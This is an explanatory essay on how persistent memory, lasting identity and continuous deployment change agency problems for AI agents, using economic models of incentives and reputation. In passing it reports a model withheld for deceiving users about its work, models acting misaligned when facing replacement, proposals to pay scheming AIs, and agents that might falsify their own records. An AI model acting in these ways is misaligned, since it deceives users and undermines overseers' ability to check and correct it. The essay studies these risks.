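# Persistent Memory and Long-Running AI Agents: Stronger Incentives and New Agency Risks

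## What persists in an AI agent, and what an agency problem is

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, with a language model choosing each step. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) divides the rest of the program into planning, memory and tool use. The agent splits a large task into smaller ones, stores information outside the model, and calls on other software to search, write or make payments. A session is one bounded run of the program, and persistent memory is information the agent can write in one session and read in a later one.

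Companies now sell agents that have persistent memory, keep a name and run day and night. A firm that delegates work to an agent can reward or penalise it tomorrow for what it did today only if something links the agent's later work to its earlier work. That link may also preserve unwanted aims, let the agent accumulate knowledge about the people who check its work, and give outsiders stored information to corrupt.

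### Why a language model keeps nothing by default

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and do not change when the model is used. To generate a reply, the surrounding software gives the model text, such as instructions, the conversation so far, and search results, and the model computes a continuation piece by piece. The space for this text is called the context window. Even within one conversation, the model has the earlier turns only because the software supplies them again. When the session ends and the software discards the text, the next session starts with the same weights but none of that text.

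Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger context window improves recall within a session, but nothing in it carries over automatically to the next. If an agent seems to remember something from last Tuesday, its software saved information then and added it to the context window today.

### Where an agent's memory sits, and who controls it

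The simplest form of persistent memory is a folder of text files. OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own computers, works this way, and its makers say there is "no hidden state". One file holds the user's preferences and another holds lasting facts and decisions; the software loads both at the start of a session. It also keeps dated daily notes but automatically loads only today's and yesterday's. If the long-term file grows too big, the software leaves it intact on disk but gives the model a shortened copy, so a fact can be saved in the file and still not reach the model. The owner can open, edit or delete any of these files, and so can the agent or any other program with permission to write to the folder.

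OpenClaw's makers warn that a note in such a file can preserve the context of an approval but cannot enforce a policy. To set hard limits, the owner has to use the program's approval settings or a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that restricts what the agent can access.

Files that load in full soon take up too much of the context window, so many agents also keep a larger archive and search it. The software turns each note or past exchange into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the current question, and retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest. OpenClaw can combine this with keyword matching, which catches exact terms such as an order number. Its owner can still read, correct and delete every entry, but it is hard to know which entries matter, because the agent's behaviour depends on the few that each search returns. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can draw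 on a user's past chats, and it sometimes lists the sources it used below a reply. OpenAI cautions on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that the list may leave out some of what shaped the response.

In another approach, a background process writes the memories. ChatGPT's first memory feature, which appeared in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a process that reads across many conversations and writes a running account of the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the new memory system it built on that process in 2026. One benefit is that memories stay current, so after the trip "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore". But nobody decides line by line what to keep. OpenClaw has a similar process, which moves a note into the long-term file only if it passes several thresholds, including how often the note has come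 up in searches and how varied those searches were. Lin and colleagues add that a summariser fully authorised to write to memory can still turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact.

ChatGPT users can read a summary of what it remembers and type in corrections, although OpenAI says the summary may not include everything that memory can draw on. Deleting a fact is harder, because the user has to check the saved memories, the summary, old chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Telling ChatGPT not to mention the fact leaves its source in place, and deleting a chat may leave behind a separate memory saved from it. After a saved memory is deleted, OpenAI may still keep logs of it for up to 30 days.

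Finally, a developer can put past sessions into the weights by training the model on them. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, but by default it does not train on content from business accounts. If a developer serves one model to everyone, such training changes it for everyone, and deleting the chat later does not reverse the training. No one can look up a single memory in the weights. People with access can read the numbers, but Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, note that the computation behind them is hard to reconstruct.

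Some systems store memory in a form between text and weights. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, which leaves the trained weights unchanged and records each update in a separate grid of numbers. To correct a fact in that grid, an auditor would need evidence of which updates produced it. Someone who wants to know what an agent retains from week to week is much more likely to find out if its memory is stored as text.

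### Memory, identity and continuous deployment

People who discuss "persistent agents" tend to conflate an agent's memory, its lasting identity and its continuous operation. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* lists memory separately from an agent's login credentials and from its "persistent agent profile", which ties the agent to a particular user across sessions. That profile helps the agent recognise its user, but reputation depends on other people recognising the agent. A persistent identity, in this sense, is a name or account that other people recognise over time and associate with a record of conduct.

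Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent would have a lasting identity without memory if it began every Monday with an empty context but always traded under the same account at a wholesale marketplace, where suppliers can see three years of prompt payment. It would have memory without a lasting identity if it kept detailed notes on every supplier but opened a new account whenever the old one collected complaints. Continuous deployment requires neither memory nor a lasting identity, since the agent could run all night watching prices while the software clears its context after each check.

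The firm can also keep its own history of what the agent bought and how each order turned out. The agent cannot edit this outside record and need not be able to read it. Even an agent with no memory can therefore have a track record with the firm.

Current products tend to combine these features. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own computer and can keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory and then learns how that person likes to work. The user chooses what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

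Meta's competing agent, Muse, is free. Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If so, Meta would earn more when people buy more through Muse, which raises the question of whose interests the agent serves when it makes purchases.

### What "the same agent" refers to

TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that at launch every dot ran on one existing model, GPT-6 Astra, and each had its own cloud computer. Many agents therefore share one set of weights, though each has its own user and memories. This raises the question of whether they are the same agent.

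If we identify an agent by its model weights, all dots running on the same model are the same agent, and a lie by one is some evidence about the others. OpenAI's conduct fits this view. The day before it launched Dots, it announced that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* recounts that executives then went to some lengths to reassure users that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra. If a company changes an existing agent's model, the agent keeps its name and memories, but its past behavior becomes a poorer guide to what it will do next.

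The answer is different for saved files, which are easy to copy. OpenClaw can import the memory files of three other agent programs (Codex, Claude Code and Hermes) and leaves the originals unchanged, so two agents then have the same notes about the past. OpenClaw keeps the imported notes in a separate folder that it searches when needed. A supplier at the marketplace sees only an account, and cannot tell whether the model or the notes behind it changed overnight.

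Another answer is the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent and receives the income from its work. Unlike weights and files, the operator has money to lose and can be held liable in court. Which answer to use depends on the purpose. The weights and files are the place to look when predicting the agent's conduct. Anyone who wants to penalize misconduct has to find the party that would bear the penalty, usually by tracing the account to its operator.

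### The agency problem

In economics, a principal is the party an agent acts for. An agency problem is the loss a principal risks when the agent has different aims and the principal cannot see everything it does. Kolt names a 1976 article by Michael Jensen and William Meckling on the theory of the firm as the classic paper, and argues that ideas developed for human agents also help explain problems with AI agents. But Kolt cautions that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent has matched.

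In the purchasing example, the firm is the principal. It sees the goods and an invoice for 100, but not how hard the agent searched. Suppose another supplier was offering the same goods for 90. The agent may have searched widely and missed the offer, or accepted the first quote, and the invoice would look the same either way. This is called hidden action, or moral hazard. Hidden information, or adverse selection, arises before the work begins. For example, the operator may know that the agent is bad at judging technical parts, while the firm cannot tell.

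The first difficulty remains even when the agent is software. A computer can log every page the agent opens, but someone has to read the log, and to find out whether a longer search would have turned up the price of 90, the firm would more or less have to do that search itself. Rauba and colleagues make a related point about systems in which one AI agent supervises others. A subordinate agent's context window is private by default, and the agent's explanation of a decision may leave out much of the reasoning behind it.

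The textbook remedy is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with an employer who cannot observe whether a gold miner works hard. A good find brings in 2,000 and a poor one 500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. Under a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard. The employer foresees this, pays the minimum of zero (the miner, in this simplified case, has no other job to go to) and expects 1,000:

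1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000

A bonus of 100 for a good find makes the effort worthwhile, and the employer's expected profit rises to about 1,433:

2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500 ≈ 1,433

The bonus works because the result is soon known and the miner is still there to collect it. The purchasing firm may have neither advantage. It may discover in June that it overpaid for an order placed in January by a session that ended that month.

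The firm could write better instructions, but only up to a point. A contract is incomplete when it leaves some circumstances unaddressed or relies on terms that a court could not check. "Buy at the best price from reliable suppliers" leaves open whether the agent should accept a 20% discount for paying three months in advance, and a judge would struggle to establish whether the supplier was reliable enough. Kolt discusses a more extreme instruction, to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The user has not specified which methods are off limits or when the agent should stop and ask.

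An agency problem can arise even if the AI agent doesn't want anything. The purchasing agent could depart from the firm's aims because its training favoured finishing quickly, or because its operator takes a commission from one of the suppliers. Rauba and colleagues go further and argue that language models can acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation. They rely partly on simulations in which models facing replacement behaved in misaligned ways. Those simulations included the conflict in the scenario, so they are better evidence that such behaviour is possible than of how often an ordinary purchasing agent would overpay.

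Who supplies the agent also matters. If an outside operator provides it for a fee, the firm can stop paying, and the operator loses income, but the agent's weights do not change. If the firm runs the agent itself, it is both principal and operator, so there is no outside income to cut off.

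## Theory: how a lasting identity can make good conduct pay

Suppose an outside operator supplies the purchasing agent and earns 10 a week for honest buying. In any week, the operator could instead have the agent overpay a supplier in return for a kickback of 60. Assume for now that the firm always finds out by the end of the week and ends the contract, and that nobody else will then hire an agent under that name.

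### One kickback against a stream of income

The operator's choice depends on how much it cares about later weeks. Economists express this as a discount factor, d, the weight between 0 and 1 that a decision-maker gives to next week's payoff relative to this week's. To an honest operator, this week's 10 counts in full, next week's counts as 10d, and so on:

10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d)

Cheating brings 60 and then nothing, so honesty pays if

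10/(1 − d) ≥ 60

So d must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. Honest income is worth 100 when d is 0.9, so the operator refuses the kickback, but only 50 when d is 0.8, so the operator takes it.

The discount factor d reflects both interest and the chance that the relationship will end for some reason other than cheating. Interest alone would not justify a value as low as 0.9, which would imply a rate of 11% a week. But if there is a 10% chance each week that the firm will drop the project, even a perfectly patient operator should value next week's 10 at 9. The firm therefore has some control over d. The more often it changes operators for reasons unrelated to their conduct, the less they have to lose by cheating.

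A known end date is worse still, because in the last week of a contract the operator has no later income to protect and would cheat. The firm expects this and places no orders that week, which leaves the operator with nothing to protect in the week before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so the firm never places an order. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023) point out in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* that people in experiments often cooperate early on anyway. One explanation is that each side thinks the other might be the cooperative sort, so both keep cooperating until the end is near.

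An AI agent that values nothing beyond its current session has a discount factor of 0. If the agent makes the choice and the payoffs are its own, it cheats no matter how long the firm would have kept it, because cheating yields 60 in that session and behaving well yields 10.

So far the firm has caught every kickback. Suppose instead that it catches one with probability p, and that an operator who gets away with it carries on as before. At d = 0.9, honesty pays if

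60 + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 100 ≤ 100

so p must be at least 5/9, or about 56%. That is a lot to ask of a firm that sees only the goods and an invoice. If its audits catch one kickback in ten, the operator stays honest only if d is just over 0.98.

Slow detection weakens deterrence as much as missed detection does. If the firm needs one more week to discover the inflated price, the operator can cheat twice before losing the contract. It then collects 60 + 0.9 × 60 = 114, more than the 100 from staying honest. If discovery takes months, deterrence is much weaker still.

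The operator may also come back under a new name. Say the firm catches every kickback, but the operator is earning its full 10 again n weeks after cheating. Honesty pays if

60 + 0.9ⁿ × 100 ≤ 100

The left side is 103 after eight weeks and 99 after nine, so re-entry has to take at least nine weeks. If someone can open a new account and win customers in an afternoon, even certain detection won't deter them from misconduct.

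### Promises that both sides have to keep

Economists call an informal agreement a relational contract when each side keeps it without a court because it values the future of the relationship. Fahn and colleagues' general condition is that what a party would lose from next period onwards by breaking the agreement must be at least 1/d times what it would gain today. At d = 0.9, the operator would lose 100 and gain 50 (a kickback of 60 in place of a week's pay of 10). It keeps the agreement because 100 is more than 50/0.9, which is about 56.

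The operator's loss from being caught depends on what it could earn elsewhere. If it could then place the agent with another customer for 5 a week, cheating would bring 60 + 0.9 × 50 = 105, and honesty would no longer be more profitable. To prevent cheating, the firm has to offer noticeably more than the operator's alternatives. In the standard example from economics, an employer pays security guards above the going rate and dismisses any found asleep.

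But wages already paid do not motivate anyone. The guard stays awake for the sake of next month's high wage, so the guard has to believe that the employer will go on paying it. Suppose the firm promises the operator a one-off bonus for a good year, and that the arrangement is worth 4 a week to the firm after everything it pays. If the operator would leave over a broken promise, breaking it costs the firm

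0.9 × 4/(1 − 0.9) = 36

The firm can credibly promise 30, but it can credibly promise 50 only in a contract that a court can enforce.

Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson showed in 1989 that the two sides' conditions combine into one: an agreement can hold if the total both would lose by ending it is at least as large as the total both could gain by breaking it. This works because payments can shift the benefit to whichever side is more tempted to break the agreement. Jonathan Levin added in 2003 that the parties can continue after a breach instead of separating, on terms that leave the offender no better off than if it had left. This deters breaches just as strongly and wastes less.

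The theory depends on payments that both sides value. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that developers typically train AI agents to pursue narrow goals, such as increasing the number of customers served, and ask what kind of record-keeping or money could serve the same purpose as payments for these agents. The theory therefore fits a firm and an operator much better than a firm and a language model.

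The principal may also have private reasons to break its word. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, Halac (2008) studies an employer that knows how good its alternatives are and a worker who does not. If the employer has most of the bargaining power and secretly has good alternatives, it wants to look committed, promise generous bonuses, and then leave without paying. Workers who suspect this put in less effort. Halac gives the example of Eastman Kodak, which had to introduce a formal plan guaranteeing severance pay when a possible takeover worried its staff. A company that knows it will retire an AI model next month is in a similar position to the employer with hidden alternatives.

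This bears on proposals to pay AI systems for cooperation. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris argue that developers might pay schemers, which they define as AIs so misaligned that they conspire against people, to reveal their misalignment and work with developers. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but they argue that weaker ones may have no better option. LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)* lists two essays that Lukas Finnveden published that August, one on being honest with AIs and one on cooperating with unaligned ones.

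The developer's honesty matters here because the AI has to believe the offer. Developers often test models in invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer of payment is another test. It usually cannot sue, and it may not be running when the payment is due. One remedy is to make the promise to everyone, so that breaking it does the developer more harm. Levin, in separate work on firms, found that a commitment to a whole workforce can motivate people more than individual commitments, though it leaves the firm less flexible. By the same logic, a developer that cheated one model under a public policy would damage its credibility with every later model that learned of it.

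Another remedy is to rely less on trust. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term over attempts to make people's long-term promises more credible. Faster payments also lose less value to discounting. To a decision-maker with a weekly d of 0.9, a payment due in 20 weeks is worth only 12% of its face value, even if it is certain to arrive. If an AI cares about nothing after its session, payments made later won't influence it.

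### Working hard to look able

An operator may have reason to do good work even if no customer has promised it anything, because other firms may look at its results, conclude that its agent is capable, and pay more for the agent later. Economists call this incentive career concerns. The standard model is in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999). *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics, but the results stay qualitatively the same.

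In Holmstrom's model, a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability exactly. Employers see output but not effort, and each period they pay in advance what they expect the manager to produce. Extra effort today would raise output, and employers would attribute part of the rise to ability and pay higher wages in future. In equilibrium employers are not fooled, because they know the manager has this incentive and allow for it. But the manager still cannot slack off, because output below what employers expect would look like low ability.

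The incentive fades as employers learn the manager's ability. If their initial uncertainty about ability is as large as the uncertainty luck adds to a single result, the first result gets half the weight in their new estimate, the second gets a third, and the ninth only a tenth. Once they know the manager's ability, another good result doesn't change their estimate, so effort falls towards zero.

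Holmstrom then lets ability drift over time, so that employers never finish learning. Effort now settles at a steady level. If w is the weight employers give to the latest result, an extra dollar of output is eventually worth this much to the manager:

dw/(1 − d(1 − w))

At d = 0.9 and w = 0.5, that comes to 82 cents, and at w = 0.1 it comes to 47 cents. Only a manager who does not discount the future gets the full dollar and works as hard as is efficient.

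An AI agent with fixed weights is like the manager whose ability soon becomes known, especially if thousands of copies are at work and customers share their experiences. Changing the model makes the agent's ability uncertain again, which renews the operator's reason to impress customers. The incentive also depends on customers who can see results and compete for good agents. There is no such competition when a firm keeps its agent's results to itself or when an operator has only one possible customer.

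### What happens when names are cheap

Relational contracts and career concerns both depend on a record staying attached to whoever earned it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) ask what happens when anyone can drop a name and start again, as people could on the early internet with a new email address.

In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each period, a fixed share of members leaves and as many newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up the past actions taken under any name.

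If members cannot change names, they can sustain nearly full cooperation with a mild rule, which is to defect only against someone who broke the rule last period. If new names are free, a member can defect, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. The whole population could threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single defection, but then one malicious member, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

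Treating newcomers badly can discourage people from misbehaving and then returning under a new name. Under a rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established members, who sometimes take advantage of them. If 10% of members leave each period, Friedman and Resnick's formula implies that established members must do this in about 58% of such meetings to make changing names unattractive. The average payoff per period then falls from 1 to about 0.95. They prove that no other arrangement does significantly better if the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. The rule also harms newcomers who have done nothing wrong, because nobody can tell them apart from offenders with a new name. On eBay, for example, a seller might make a new buyer wait until the cheque clears but ship at once to an established one.

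An entry fee does the same job openly. If the operator of the purchasing agent could be back at full income the week after cheating, a new name would have to cost at least 56 to deter it:

60 + 0.9 × (100 − 56) ≈ 100

A small honest operator that expected to earn 5 a week, worth 50 in all, would then stay out. Friedman and Resnick make the general objection that a fee high enough to deter the richest offenders also keeps out some honest people.

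A bond costs an honest operator less, because the operator gets its money back. If the operator forfeited the bond as soon as the firm caught it cheating, a bond of 50 would be enough to cancel the gain from cheating. But someone has to decide whether the operator cheated, and both sides have to trust that judgement.

Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. The issuer checks who is applying, but a cryptographic technique called a blind signature keeps it from learning which identifier that person gets. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never sees. Each member can then be anonymous but still have only one reputation to lose.

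An operator can copy an AI agent as often as it likes, so a limit of one identifier per agent would restrain nobody, and the limit has to apply to operators instead. Hadfield and Koh note that the infrastructure for identifying and registering AI agents is missing. One option they discuss is to require every agent that enters a contract to be registered to a human or company that is legally accountable for what it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control, and people give AI agents increasingly general instructions. The alternative is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, which would require it to have assets of its own that a court could seize.

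### When a good reputation is worth stealing from

In the kickback example the temptation was always 60. In practice, customers trust a reputable agent with more money, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this effect for markets such as those forming around ERC-8004, a proposed standard on the Ethereum blockchain that gives each agent a lasting token and a public record of feedback. The token shows which blockchain address controls the agent, but that address need not be linked to a verified person or company.

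An agent in the model has a reputation level, F, which is how well customers rate it, and a maturity, M, which is how much evidence supports that rating. Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine v, the amount of business customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical version, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent rated 0.9 gets 0.9 of the maximum business if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 0.19 if its maturity is 0.04. Each period, the rating moves part of the way towards the latest feedback, and maturity moves towards the current level of activity.

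The agent, or whoever controls it, then chooses between two payoffs. An honest period brings a fee on the business, minus the cost of tying up a deposit and the cost of providing good quality:

f × v − a × s × v − c(q)

Here f is the fee rate, s the deposit as a share of business, a the cost of tying up each unit of deposit, and c(q) the cost of quality q, which improves later ratings. Deviating brings a share θ of the business, minus the forfeited deposit and a fixed cost k of starting again:

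(θ − s) × v − k

After deviating, the agent either restarts under a new identity with almost no reputation or keeps the old one with a worse rating.

Gatta and colleagues set the fee at 6%, the share that can be stolen at 70%, and the reset cost at 5% of the maximum business. For example, suppose the maximum business is 1,000 per period, d is 0.9, no deposit is required, and, as a limiting case, reputation barely changes from one period to the next. Restarting then costs 50, and the new identity, which starts with business of 10, earns about 5 in later fees.

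| Business entrusted per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 95 |
| 446 | 268 | 268 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 655 |

An agent with a modest reputation stays honest, but one with an excellent reputation steals. Each extra unit of business is worth 0.7, once, to an agent that steals. To an honest agent it is worth 0.06/(1 − d) over time, which is 0.6 at d = 0.9 and 1.2 at d = 0.95. With no deposit, the temptation to steal therefore grows with reputation when d is below about 0.91. Above that, a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. A long good record therefore does not prove that it is safe to hand over a larger sum.

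A deposit, which blockchain users call a stake, changes this. For an agent that looks no further than the current period, the stake at which stealing stops paying is

(θ − f − k/v_max)/(1 − a)

where v_max is the maximum business. If tying up money costs 3% per period, that is (0.70 − 0.06 − 0.05)/0.97, or about 61% of the business it handles. An agent with a d of 0.9 needs much less. In the limiting case of slow-moving reputation, the formulas imply that a stake of about 8% leaves no reputation at which stealing pays. The agent's future income does most of the work and the deposit covers the shortfall.

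However, Gatta and colleagues prove that an agent that stays honest never provides better quality in response to a larger stake, and may provide worse, because it earns less from each unit of business. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation to be dishonest for agents with a lot of business, although in the limiting case it never turns an honest agent into a dishonest one. They leave open what happens when the cost of the stake exceeds the fee. They advise setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires.

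They also solved the full model numerically, with 300 values each for rating, maturity and quality. Larger stakes and higher discount factors generally reduced the share of reputations at which stealing pays. The simple formulas matched the full solution almost exactly when ratings moved by 0.1% of the gap each period, but matched it less closely as that figure rose to 20%. When ratings moved quickly, the temptation to steal no longer consistently rose or fell as reputation improved.

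In another numerical result, forcing an offender to restart under a new identity generally deterred theft better than letting it keep the old one. Keeping the old identity deters less because ratings are averages. If each period's feedback has a weight of 10%, an agent rated 0.9 that steals everything it can is still rated 0.81 afterwards, and its long history is intact. This result is compatible with Friedman and Resnick, despite the apparent contradiction, because the offender is hurt by losing the value of its record. A market can fail to impose that loss either because new names are easy to get or because a rating under an old name falls too little after a theft. In the model, the market determines whether an offender restarts or keeps its identity, while a real operator would choose whichever hurt it less.

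Gatta and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration and have not yet fitted the model to data from agent markets. The figures of 0.91 and 8% show how the forces interact and should not be used to set a real deposit.

### Whose future counts

In the kickback example, the operator weighed present against future payoffs, so the results would have been the same even if the model had a discount factor of 0. The operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what it may do unsupervised. If dishonest buying loses customers, the operator has a reason to change any of these, just as a haulage company that pays for accidents has a reason to service its lorries.

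Penalizing the operator works only to the extent that the operator controls the agent. A penalty gives the operator a reason to look for misconduct but doesn't help find it, and the operator has its own agency problem with a model whose decisions it can't fully interpret. The operator also can't lose more than it has, so a company with assets of 20 and no other business will not worry much about a fine of 60. This is one argument for collecting a deposit in advance.

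When a firm runs the agent itself, there is no outside income to cut off, but the firm can still record what each model did and stop using the ones that did badly. This selection improves the firm's results even if no model anticipates it. Replacement works as an incentive only if the model takes the prospect into account when choosing what to do. Hadfield and Koh find the evidence on whether language models have stable preferences thin and disputed, and only experiments can settle whether models respond to the prospect of being replaced.

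Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what a trained agent is actually optimising. As long as that is so, a firm has reason to want a penalty available. Hadfield and Koh also consider the possibility that developers could design agents with no tendency to shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement redundant.

### An outside record does the work of memory

The conditions for honesty depend on the chance that the firm detects a kickback, how customers treat the name afterwards, and how much the decision-maker values later income, not on what the agent remembers. The first two require the firm or a third party to keep a record. In Friedman and Resnick's model, too, the system keeps the history of play, and members look each other up in it.

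Suppose the purchasing agent starts every Monday with an empty context. The firm's audit finds January's inflated order and posts the finding to the agent's marketplace account, and other customers leave. The operator loses its income, and because it could foresee this in January, it had a reason to refuse the kickback. Now suppose the agent remembers every purchase perfectly, but nobody audits the orders and the account has no public history. Nobody faces any consequences for the kickback, even though the agent remembers it.

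Even if the model itself weighs the future, it only needs to know, when it chooses, that someone will check the order and that the result will affect something it values. The firm can put that in the model's instructions at the start of each session, so the model does not have to remember the past.

An agent's private memory is also unreliable evidence of its conduct, because the agent can change it. Hadfield and Koh warn that without robust record-keeping, AI agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite Harry Pei's finding that when participants can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among those who stay in the market for a long time, but can sometimes survive among those who stay for a moderate time. A long-lived agent that controls its own records is therefore hard to trust.

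An AI that is owed something also has trouble checking its developer's record. To judge whether the developer keeps its promises, the AI would need to know how earlier promises turned out, but it sees only the text that the developer's software supplies. Notes from its own past sessions would help only if the developer could not alter them. A history kept by a third party would help both the AI and the developer.

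The record does not need to last forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, an operator that expects to be without income until the ninth week after cheating prefers to stay honest. If the firm can enforce such a suspension under the old name, it does not need a permanent ban to deter cheating, and with a permanent ban it would lose a good supplier whenever an audit wrongly found cheating.

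## Theory: what a principal loses by keeping the same agent

Keeping the same operator for years gives it income worth protecting, but also reasons and opportunities to act against the firm. Economists have identified several ways this happens in human organisations. Whether their results apply to AI agents depends on the agent's goals, what the firm can observe, and how much of the agent's knowledge a successor can take over.

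### Hiding ability to avoid higher targets

Suppose the firm pays the operator 10 a week to handle 100 orders. An ordinary agent costs its operator 10 a week in computing and human checking, so the operator breaks even. A better agent does the same work for 6, and its operator keeps 4. The firm cannot see these costs. If the operator of the better agent handled 150 orders one week, at a cost of 9, the firm would realise how good the agent was and expect 150 orders for 9 from then on, which would leave the operator with no profit. So the operator handles only 100 and hides what the agent can do. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because a good result permanently raises the target.

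The firm could try paying the operator to reveal what its agent can do. At a discount factor d of 0.9, keeping 4 a week from next week onwards is worth 36, so the operator would want at least

9 + 4 + 36 = 49

for the week in which it handles 150 orders. But the operator of an ordinary agent could also handle 150 orders for one week, at a cost of 15, then take the 49 and leave. With these numbers, the firm can find a payment that only the better operator would accept if d is no more than one third, which means that operators expect to be gone soon.

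In the classic version of the problem, the principal cannot legally commit to future terms, as with a regulator that may be unable to bind its successors. *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information* (Malcomson, 2012) shows that private firms without this restriction face a similar problem when they rely on informal agreements. In the model, no court can verify the agent's effort, and only the agent knows its cost of effort, which stays the same over time and can take any value in a range. The model also assumes that the two sides could not sustain fully efficient effort even if both knew the cost, and that once the principal learns it, they make the best arrangement still open to them. Under those conditions, no informal agreement can get agents at every cost level to reveal their costs.

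If the differences between agents are large enough, the parties can still sort them into broad groups, and this produces more than treating everyone alike. Malcomson's examples are employees in pay grades and Toyota's suppliers, which the company placed in a few categories. Agents within a group remain indistinguishable for as long as the relationship lasts.

The assumptions are realistic for an operator, which pays the computing bills and knows what its agent can do. But if the operator uses a model that anyone can rent, the firm can check what the agent can do by running the same model on last month's orders, an option that an employer of people lacks. This works less well if the agent's skill comes from the operator's own notes and tools. It is doubtful that the ratchet effect applies to the model itself, because the model would have to prefer lighter work in later sessions. The firm raises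 targets because it keeps track of good results, so the outside record that deters kickbacks can also discourage an operator from showing its agent's best work.

### Becoming costly to replace

In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) study a manager who spends a firm's money on projects that the manager can run better than any likely successor. The firm cannot recover the money. The board does not interfere, either because it knows too little or because it approves of the general strategy. The manager then negotiates pay, which depends on how much more the firm earns under this manager than it would under a replacement.

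For example, suppose an investment of I brings in 20√I under the current manager and 16√I under a replacement. The manager owns 20% of the firm and receives half the difference as pay.

| Investment | Income under the manager | Income under a replacement | Manager's pay | Firm's value before pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 160 | 20 | 100 |
| 196 | 280 | 224 | 28 | 84 |

An investment of 100 is best for the firm, but the manager prefers 196 because the extra pay outweighs the loss on the shares. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a railroad manager who puts spare cash into the railroad when shareholders would do better with a dividend. The manager can have this incentive even if he doesn't enjoy running railroads.

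They say the same logic applies to anyone who values a job, such as a secretary who keeps files in a way nobody else can follow. An AI agent's memory could also make it hard to replace. Suppose a replacement without the agent's three years of notes on suppliers would make mistakes costing the firm 50 while it learned. The operator could then raise its price by up to 5 a week before the firm would gain by switching (at d = 0.9, 5 a week is worth 50). The firm would also tolerate dishonesty that cost it less than 5 a week. The threat to end the contract, which kept the operator honest in the kickback example, would no longer be credible.

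However, a successor can copy an AI agent's knowledge far more easily than a person's. If the firm holds the notes as plain text, it can hand them to another agent in seconds, although a different model may make poorer use of them. If the operator holds the notes, or the knowledge is in trained weights, the firm is in much the same position as the secretary's employer. The operator clearly wants to keep the firm as a customer. Replacing the model gets more expensive as its notes accumulate, even if the model has no wish to stay and nobody planned it that way.

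### An understanding with the supervisor

The firm might hire a reviewer to sample orders and report any that look overpriced. A reviewer on a fixed salary who gets nothing from the operator has no reason to lie, so the firm learns what the reviewer knows and pays only the salary. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) asks what happens if the supervisor and the agent can exchange favours that the principal cannot see.

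In Tirole's example, a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and can understate how many there are. The firm sees only that the pieces arrived. If a bad report would cost the worker 20, both are better off exchanging a clean report for any favour that costs the worker less than 20 and benefits the engineer. In this extreme case, the engineer never reports a fault, and the firm gains nothing by employing the engineer. If the firm can later observe something about quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that and get some useful supervision.

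The favours are rarely cash, because cash is too easy to use as evidence. Tirole cites Michel Crozier's research on the French state tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency, where foremen tended to side with their staff and got a calmer workplace in return. Defence contractors gave jobs to civil servants they had dealt with, and could say they had hired them for their talent.

Such an understanding is usually a relational contract, kept for the sake of future favours, but this one harms the firm. At d = 0.9, a reviewer who receives favours worth 3 a week would lose future favours worth 27 by filing an honest report. Tirole concludes that organisations may want to keep some relationships short, and gives outside consultants and anonymous journal referees as examples. Organisations may also impose rigid rules that leave supervisors little discretion.

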